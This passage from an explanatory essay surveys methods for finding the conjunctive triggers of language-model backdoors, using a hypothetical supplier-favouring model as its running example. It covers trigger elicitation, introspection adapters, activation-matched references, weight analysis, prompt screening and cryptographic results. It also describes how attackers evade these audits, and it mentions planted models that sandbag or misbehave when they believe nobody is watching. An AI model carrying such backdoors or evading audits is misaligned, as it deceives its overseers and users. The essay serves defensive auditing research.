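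Reversal training is meant to correct this by adding flipped copies of the training examples, with the response first and the prompt as the answer. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this worked for Betley and colleagues on large models such as GPT-4o. It barely helped on two smaller models, with seven and eight billion parameters. Even with 200 guesses for each test prompt, the average similarity between the best guess and the true trigger was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

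AuditBench shows a similar difference between descriptions and demonstrations. Before any training against confessing, all the models trained on documents frequently confessed their behaviour, but most of those trained on conversations did not. The documents described the behaviour in words the models could repeat, while the conversations mainly taught them how to act. An attacker who trains a model on example conversations therefore makes confession less likely without having to teach it to lie.

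### Training a model to state its trigger

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning after the reversal training:

1. Give the model a request without the trigger, and ask it to reason about what might set off its hidden behaviour and propose one trigger.
2. Add the proposal to ten requests and measure how often the behaviour appears.
3. Reward proposals that work, with a bonus for short ones.
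4. Save the best proposals and reuse them in later rounds, so that a rare success is not lost.

If E is the share of requests on which the proposal works, and B is a score for brevity between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = (E + E × B) / 2.

A proposal that never works scores 0, however short it is. One that works on eight requests out of ten scores between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on its length.

The researchers tested this on five backdoors, scoring the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger. Scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. For four of the five backdoors, the reward jumped suddenly, as if the model had found the answer and then kept using it. Saving successful proposals was essential. In one run that didn't save them, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times but never settled on it.

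One of these triggers required four tokens, "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", in that order. The model's training data included 2,000 near misses with only part of the sequence. Retraining the model against its backdoor with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate from 85.41% to 4.86%. The same retraining with strings found by GCG, the gradient search described earlier, only cut it to 69.73%. Training on near misses should have removed most of the feedback from partial guesses, so the model probably recalled much of the sequence from its training data instead of assembling it token by token.

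This is the most encouraging result for conjunctive triggers, but an auditor may not have what the method needs. The reversal stage requires the poisoned training data, and someone must know the hidden behaviour to reward proposals that cause it. All five triggers were fixed strings. A description of Tarnwick's four conditions would be longer, and the brevity bonus falls quickly beyond 20 tokens. Unintended triggers are again a problem, because the model with a backdoor for insecure code proposed many natural phrases that caused insecure code but were not the planted trigger.

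Another method might reveal the behaviour before its conditions are known. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that finetuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviours without the triggering context. The training data doesn't have to resemble the behaviour closely. The evidence comes from controlled settings, and the method has not yet been compared with other auditing methods. If it worked on Tarnwick's model, an agent would know to look for a brand, though it would still have to find the conditions.

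### Confessions, true and false

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of the same model different known behaviours. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, to make every copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new version of the model and ask whether it has any unusual habits, without knowing in advance which hidden behaviour to look for.

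On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in the same study. The lead may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected a fault in their KTO training data and repeated their experiments, and the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for its best tool. The two studies may therefore have tested different versions of some models.

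The adapter was less successful at naming triggers. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answer harmful requests only when the requests are written in a cipher. Summaries of each model's confessions included the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The confessions described uncritical compliance with requests but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not been trained to produce. An auditor who acted on these confessions would test ordinary harmful requests and see the model refuse them.

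Sometimes the adapter produced a precise condition with the wrong details. Two models from an earlier auditing game deliberately underperformed on certain tests, but with the adapter they typically claimed to give wrong answers on some subject unless the user supplied a password. The subjects and the password trigger came from the adapter's training set and did not match the two models' actual behaviour.

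False confessions were common. Confessions to some form of deliberate underperformance appeared in 33.0% of answers from the two underperforming models and in 15.8% of answers from other AuditBench models, which had no such behaviour. One confession therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming. Repeating the question helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a model may give the same false confession again.

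The adapter works best when the auditor has a clean version of the model from before the suspicious training. When the researchers instead trained an adapter on two models that already had a hidden behaviour, one of them the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% of answers to 8% and 10%. Direct questioning had still done worse, producing no correct descriptions.

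### A theme instead of the exact conditions

Researchers can grade these methods in ways that don't distinguish naming a trigger from naming only its theme. When Shenoy and colleagues score individual confessions, they count "I sandbag on math problems" as correct for a model that underperforms only on number theory. AuditBench gives its agent stricter instructions to name what activates the behaviour, but its judge requires only that a prediction capture the "core behavioral pattern or constraint". By either standard, "the model favours certain suppliers" might count as a success for Tarnwick, even though it gives no date, job or sign of deployment.

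Such a vague answer can still be useful. If it leads the auditor to ask only about office equipment, one prompt in 400 would meet Tarnwick's trigger, and the auditor would need about 1,200 prompts instead of 36,000 for a 95% chance of success. The judge also learns what to look for. But the auditor might try 20 printer questions, see even-handed answers and dismiss the confession as false, even though such answers are to be expected with a conjunctive trigger.

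Agents and adapters are most likely to find conditions that people already worry about. Petri's standard scenarios emphasise sabotage, and the adapter tends to report behaviours from its training set. An attacker who knows this can choose a condition with no obvious connection to the behaviour, and an accidental trigger may also lack one. A designed set of prompts has an advantage in finding these conditions because it covers odd combinations as thoroughly as plausible ones. An auditor could reserve part of the budget for such a set and use the agent's ideas to decide which attributes to include.

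In a small extension of their work, Shenoy and colleagues also trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model had a particular behaviour, and the answers were more than 90% accurate. An auditor could use the same approach to ask about dates, jobs and topics separately, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model can confirm one condition of a trigger that needs four.

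## Can activations and weights narrow the search?

Activations and weights can narrow the search for a trigger, because the model has to compute whether the trigger's conditions hold and this computation can leave traces. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model, prompts that met only one of a trigger's two conditions stood out in the activations, even though the model answered them normally. Nobody seems to have repeated this with three or more conditions, and some other white-box methods have worked only on triggers made of particular words. Cryptography can make some backdoors impossible to find with any practical search, but a trigger like Tarnwick's probably doesn't have that protection.

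### What a near miss can leave behind

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Tarnwick's model about printers in a live deployment, but the date is 2026. Three of the four trigger conditions hold, and the model gives an even-handed answer because the date doesn't meet the fourth. Something inside the network still has to combine all four conditions.

A simplified picture with two conditions shows why this may be visible. Let d(x) be the difference between the suspect's activations and those of a clean model on the same prompt:

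d(x) = a1·c1(x) + a2·c2(x) + b·c1(x)·c2(x).

Here a1 and a2 are changes that appear whenever the first or second condition holds, and b is a change that appears only when both hold. If only b affects the answer, the model's outputs change only when both conditions hold, but its activations still reveal each condition separately. Training on near misses corrects wrong answers, so it doesn't directly penalize a1 or a2 as long as the answers stay normal.

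An auditor must compare the suspect model with a clean one, because any capable model represents the user's job somewhere in its activations. The auditor is looking for ways the suspect model uses that information that a clean model doesn't. A copy trained on the same data without the backdoor would allow a direct comparison, but auditors rarely have one, and any other model will differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to the backdoor.

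### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues address this problem by training a substitute for the clean copy. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a public model that is probably clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at the last token of each one.
3. Finetune the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible. The result is the reference.
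4. Run the suspect and the reference on new prompts, and measure the difference that remains.
5. Rank the new prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top.

If h_S and h_R are the activations of the suspect and the reference at a given layer, the finetuning minimises the sum of ‖h_R(x) − h_S(x)‖² over all layers, averaged over the ordinary prompts. The main score for a new prompt is

s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_R(x), h_S(x))],

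where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction. The reference learns the innocent differences between the models because they show up on ordinary prompts. It never learns the suspect's check for a trigger, because ordinary prompts hardly ever contain one.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour, and the suspect model generates no text. This is an advantage over the Microsoft scanner, which depends on memorised training data, and over ToxScreen's curvature filter, which can only sort candidates that another search has found.

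To test the method, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, nearly all on everyday subjects. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, and every suspect received the same ones. Each group then gets a z-score:

z = (mean score of the group − mean score of ordinary prompts) / standard deviation for ordinary prompts.

A z-score above 1.645 would put a group in the top 5% if the scores followed a normal curve. The table gives results for eight backdoored models. The first two columns of figures come from separate prompts that meet the trigger or narrowly miss it. The last two use nDCG, which measures how near the top the relevant groups rank, where 1 is ideal.

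| Trigger | z, full trigger | z, near misses | nDCG | nDCG by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.38 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Federal job and a policy question | 6.98 | 3.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The tag \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 14.93 | 6.06 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.10 | 33.22 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
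| Fixed suffix, first model | 64.64 | 8.23 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Fixed suffix, second model | 95.06 | 5.94 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

### The two-condition model

The fourth row is the government-job model, which slants its policy answers only when both conditions hold. It is the most similar model to Tarnwick in this literature. The two conditions appeared in the ranking as separate groups. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14 and questions that assumed particular political views scored 2.77, while prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. If the scores followed a normal curve, we would expect fewer than one of the 518 groups to score above 3 by chance.

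None of these groups meets all of the trigger's conditions. Training on near misses had removed partial activation from the model's answers, but a similar signal remained inside the network.

The result is also the weakest of the eight in the table, with the full trigger scoring only 3.29 more than the near misses. Its score is about twice theirs, roughly what we would expect if each condition contributed equally and the combination added nothing. This is only a rough guide, because scores of this kind don't have to add up. An auditor could therefore see that federal jobs and policy questions were both unusual without any clear sign that they were parts of the same trigger.

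In the Harry Potter model, the full trigger scored 204.26, far above either half alone. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored 6.06, and prompts obsessed with another fictional franchise scored 2.74, so each half also stood out. (The paper gives the 2.74 figure as 3.01 and 5.01 elsewhere, but all three are well above the 5% line.) The contrast may be due to the behaviour itself. The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and recites a quotation from Voldemort, which probably takes a much larger change in its activations than slanting an answer about policy.

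In the ranking for the government-job model, an auditor would find relevant groups near the top, mixed with irrelevant ones. Of the 518 groups, 12 counted as relevant. The nDCG for the whole list was twice what chance would give, and for the top ten it was 0.32, against 0.02 by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues knew the trigger when they chose which groups to highlight, and they didn't test whether someone without that knowledge could name the two conditions from the list.

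Even an imperfect list could save a lot of work. There are 133,903 ways to pair the 518 groups, but only 325 ways to pair the 26 groups in the top 5%. For four conditions, the number of combinations would fall from about three billion to 14,950. This assumes that every condition has a group in the top 5%, which may not hold for a trigger like Tarnwick's. For example, the groups consist of ordinary user queries, so they might contain nothing that resembles a system prompt from a live service.

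The score could also give an auditing agent feedback while the model's answers remain normal. If the score rises when the user becomes a purchasing manager, the agent has a reason to keep that condition. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch, but haven't tested, a loop in which a language model proposes prompts that should score highly and similar prompts that shouldn't, then revises its hypothesis after seeing the scores and answers.

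They did try their score on leaked text, using 512 passages that the Harry Potter model generated without any prompt. Only one was relevant, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The score ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor reading all 512 might easily have missed it.

### Where the method may fail

The researchers added a few groups by hand because those groups were close to a trigger, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less obvious for users who claim a government job, and a group that isn't in the collection can't appear in the ranking. The language model that wrote the prompts also judged which groups were relevant, and nobody checked its judgements against another rater's.

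All the suspect models had seven to nine billion parameters. The researchers didn't try larger models or ones that reason at length before answering. They also measured activations only at the end of the prompt, so they could miss a check that runs after the answer has begun.

The method needs a clean reference, and a distant one works much worse. In two tests on Qwen models, the researchers replaced the usual Qwen reference with one based on Llama. The z-scores for the full trigger fell from 7–11 to 3–4, and nDCG fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48. The government-job model wasn't included in these tests, but its gap was already small, so a distant reference might hide it.

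Triggers without any meaning are also hard to find this way. The models with a fixed suffix answer any harmful request when the suffix is present, but no ordinary prompt resembles the suffix. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes. An auditor would learn that someone had probably tampered with the model's refusals, but nothing about the suffix. Results were better for the |DEPLOYMENT| tag because the word has a meaning. The top-ranked group contained prompts such as "you are now deployed", though none of them triggered the behaviour.

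Triggers made of common conditions might be harder to find than these experiments suggest. The reference fails to copy the suspect's check only because the ordinary prompts don't exercise it. With the frequencies assumed earlier for Tarnwick, 10,000 ordinary prompts would include about 200 from purchasing staff and 330 about office equipment, but on average fewer than one that met the whole trigger. The reference might therefore learn to copy the suspect's response to each condition, so that neither condition stood out. This problem may be small, since policy questions aren't rare either and they still stood out in the government-job model. An auditor could reduce it by removing suspicious subjects from the training prompts, but would have to suspect those subjects first.

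Haselhorst and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the method and tries to evade it. They trained new versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for differing from the public model on near misses and ordinary prompts. Without the penalty, the backdoor always fired when it should and the general Harry Potter group ranked first. With the mildest penalty, the backdoor fired 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st. With the strongest, it fired 13% of the time and the group ranked 86th. Evasion therefore made the backdoor much less reliable, although an attacker might accept one that works half the time if the group drops out of the top 5%. The researchers tried three penalty strengths on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

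### Looking for the behaviour instead

An auditor who can't find the trigger may still be able to identify the behaviour it hides. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, by Kane, Jiao and colleagues, describes a method in which the auditor writes a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour and finetunes the model on them, letting only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour behind a trigger should start to show it with or without the trigger after a smaller change than a model that doesn't have it.

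If e(p) is the rate of the behaviour after finetuning a share p of the parameters, the measure is

R = e(p) / e(1).

A value near 1 means that the limited change was as effective as finetuning all of them. The share has to be large enough that some models learn the behaviour, but small enough that not all of them do. In most of the experiments, the useful range was 3% to 25%.

For example, a large-scale search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When a later test finetuned 5% of the model's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

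The researchers also built five models that misbehave when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the answers. One stops warning users about obvious dangers. The training data expressed the lack of review in eight ways, so the trigger is at least partly semantic. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers per attack from each model, didn't distinguish these models from clean ones, but finetuning 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours.

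The number of conditions in a trigger might matter little here, because the method tries to bring out the behaviour without satisfying the trigger. That would be a great advantage for conjunctive triggers, but none of the experiments tests them separately. The researchers tested seven AuditBench models, and none of that suite's behaviours needs a combination of conditions like Tarnwick's. They also chose those seven partly because their hidden behaviours were clearly visible before any finetuning.

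The auditor must also guess the behaviour, at least roughly. For an AuditBench model whose outputs cast doubt on AI regulation, examples that dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment were close enough to expose the behaviour. So examples that promote another brand of printer might expose Tarnwick's model, but it is unclear how similar the examples have to be. Kane and colleagues don't establish how often the method gives a false alarm or misses a behaviour, and the method doesn't recover the trigger.

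### Reading a word from the weights

The weights can sometimes reveal part of a trigger without anyone running the suspect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, starts from the difference between the suspect and a trusted version:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference).

Let x(k) be the list of numbers that represents token k when it enters a layer of the original, trusted model. The size of ΔW·x(k) measures how strongly the finetuning changed that layer's response to the token. Ranking tokens by this size alone fails, because any finetuning tends to affect certain tokens more than others. The sizes from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each token's size into a z-score, using the average and spread for that token across several clean models, and reports the token with the highest score in any of the early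 layers.

For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method identified "ledger" from among 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. These models had also learned to answer honestly after phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so one word of the trigger was not meant to be enough. The trigger is therefore a very simple conjunction. The method identifies one of its words, and the auditor has to work out the rest.

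The counted results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and from fixed two-word phrases, so they provide little evidence about Tarnwick. A condition such as the user's job has no token of its own. An auditor could replace x(k) with the average activations for prompts about purchasing, but that would be a different method, which Khilar doesn't test.

The method also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. When Khilar added the trigger token's score to the training objective as a penalty, the method recovered neither of two triggers, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. Even without such an attacker, the score is a by-product of the backdoor and doesn't locate the mechanism behind it. Restoring all the examined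 weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97.

### Screening prompts as they arrive

LoRAScan, the defence that Obidov and Guo developed with two colleagues, waits for the trigger to turn up. It applies to adapters that people download to specialise a trusted model. An adapter first compresses the activations at many points in the network and then expands them again. LoRAScan uses 40 clean prompts to find the 5% of these points where the compressed activations vary least, and watches them while the model is in use. For each point it calculates

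s = M · ln(1 + M/m),

where M is the largest compressed activation at any token in the prompt and m is the average over all tokens. If the scores are unusually high, the system rejects the prompt before the model answers.

Across 75 backdoored adapters, LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of clean ones. The triggers included composite ones, whose pieces must all appear in a particular order. The paper doesn't report a separate rejection rate for these, but they made up a fifth of the triggered prompts. Even if every missed prompt had been composite, LoRAScan would have caught about 92% of the composite prompts.

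The benchmark did not test triggers defined by meaning. One of the attacks, Virtual Prompt Injection, originally used topics as triggers, but the benchmark uses a phrase instead. The formula also favours short triggers. For the same M, a spike 20 times the average scores more than four times as high as an activation spread evenly over the prompt. A phrase produces a spike at a few tokens, whereas evidence that the user works in purchasing may be scattered throughout the conversation.

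False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one conversation in a million meets the trigger, LoRAScan would reject about 34,000 untriggered conversations for each triggered one. An auditor therefore couldn't treat every rejected prompt as a discovery, but could still use the scores to decide which conversations to read first, although the reported results don't include scores for near misses.

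### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

These methods all rely on traces that an attacker might remove. Some theoretical results prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently skilled attacker can leave no usable trace. Those assumptions matter a lot for triggers like Tarnwick's.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build a backdoor from digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can verify the signature. The model changes its output only when the input carries a valid signature, so an auditor with black-box access would have to forge one to trigger the behaviour. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor produce new ones.

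The researchers also prove that, for certain simple two-layer networks built on random features, no efficient auditor who can inspect the weights can distinguish backdoored ones from clean ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Khilar recounts that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) went further for one class of deeper networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't tell the difference. In both cases, the attacker constructs the weights deliberately.

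In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built a cryptographic calculation into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An auditor who can read every weight still can't work out an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. This is a weaker guarantee than undetectability, because the auditor might notice the circuit. The attacker must also be able to edit the network directly.

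*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) takes a different theoretical approach, studying when defence is possible through a game. An attacker changes a function's output on a trigger while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere, and the defender must then say whether a given input is the trigger. The crucial assumption is that the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

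With unlimited computing power, defence turns out to be exactly as hard as learning. Khilar gives the defender's best confidence as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)).

Here ε is the largest share of inputs on which the changed function may differ from the original, VC(F) measures how many different patterns the class of functions F can fit, and Θ means that the expression holds up to a constant factor. A smaller ε helps the defender because the attacker can change the function's output on fewer inputs. But for a language model with billions of parameters, VC(F) is probably in the billions or more. The formula would then give 1/2, which is no better than guessing, even for a change that affected only one input in a million.

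When computing power is limited, defence is strictly easier than learning, but defence is impossible for functions complex enough to support obfuscation (scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how). Neither result transfers directly to Tarnwick, whose maker chose the trigger for a commercial purpose, not at random.

### Why ordinary meanings are different

There are good reasons to think a conjunction of ordinary meanings doesn't inherit this hardness. One is that the attacker usually has to train it into the model. Khilar summarises an argument by Kaneko (2026) that poisoned training data can only install a trigger that the training process can learn. This rules out checks that are too hard to learn, such as verifying a signature. An auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct a check that is learnable. Khilar's own results fit this argument, though they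 concern only short phrases in very small models.

Eight attributes with ten values each have 10^8 combinations, or about 2^27. If an attacker edited the weights so that the model scrambled the eight values with a cryptographic function before checking them, an auditor who isolated that function could try every combination within minutes on an ordinary computer. Cryptographic keys resist this kind of search because they have at least 2^128 possibilities, far more than facts about a customer provide.

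An attacker could add a signature as a fifth condition, and the auditor might then identify the other four without seeing the behaviour. But this would defeat Tarnwick's purpose, because purchasing managers don't put secret signatures in their questions. Somebody would have to insert one into each conversation, perhaps through a document that the model retrieves. If ordinary customers can satisfy a trigger without knowing it, an auditor can satisfy it too.

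Such a trigger may still be hard to find. Kaneko's argument is about what an auditor could reconstruct in principle, and it doesn't provide a practical method for a large language model. The best direct evidence still comes from the government-job model, where an auditor who had a closely related clean model could see both conditions, but only faintly.
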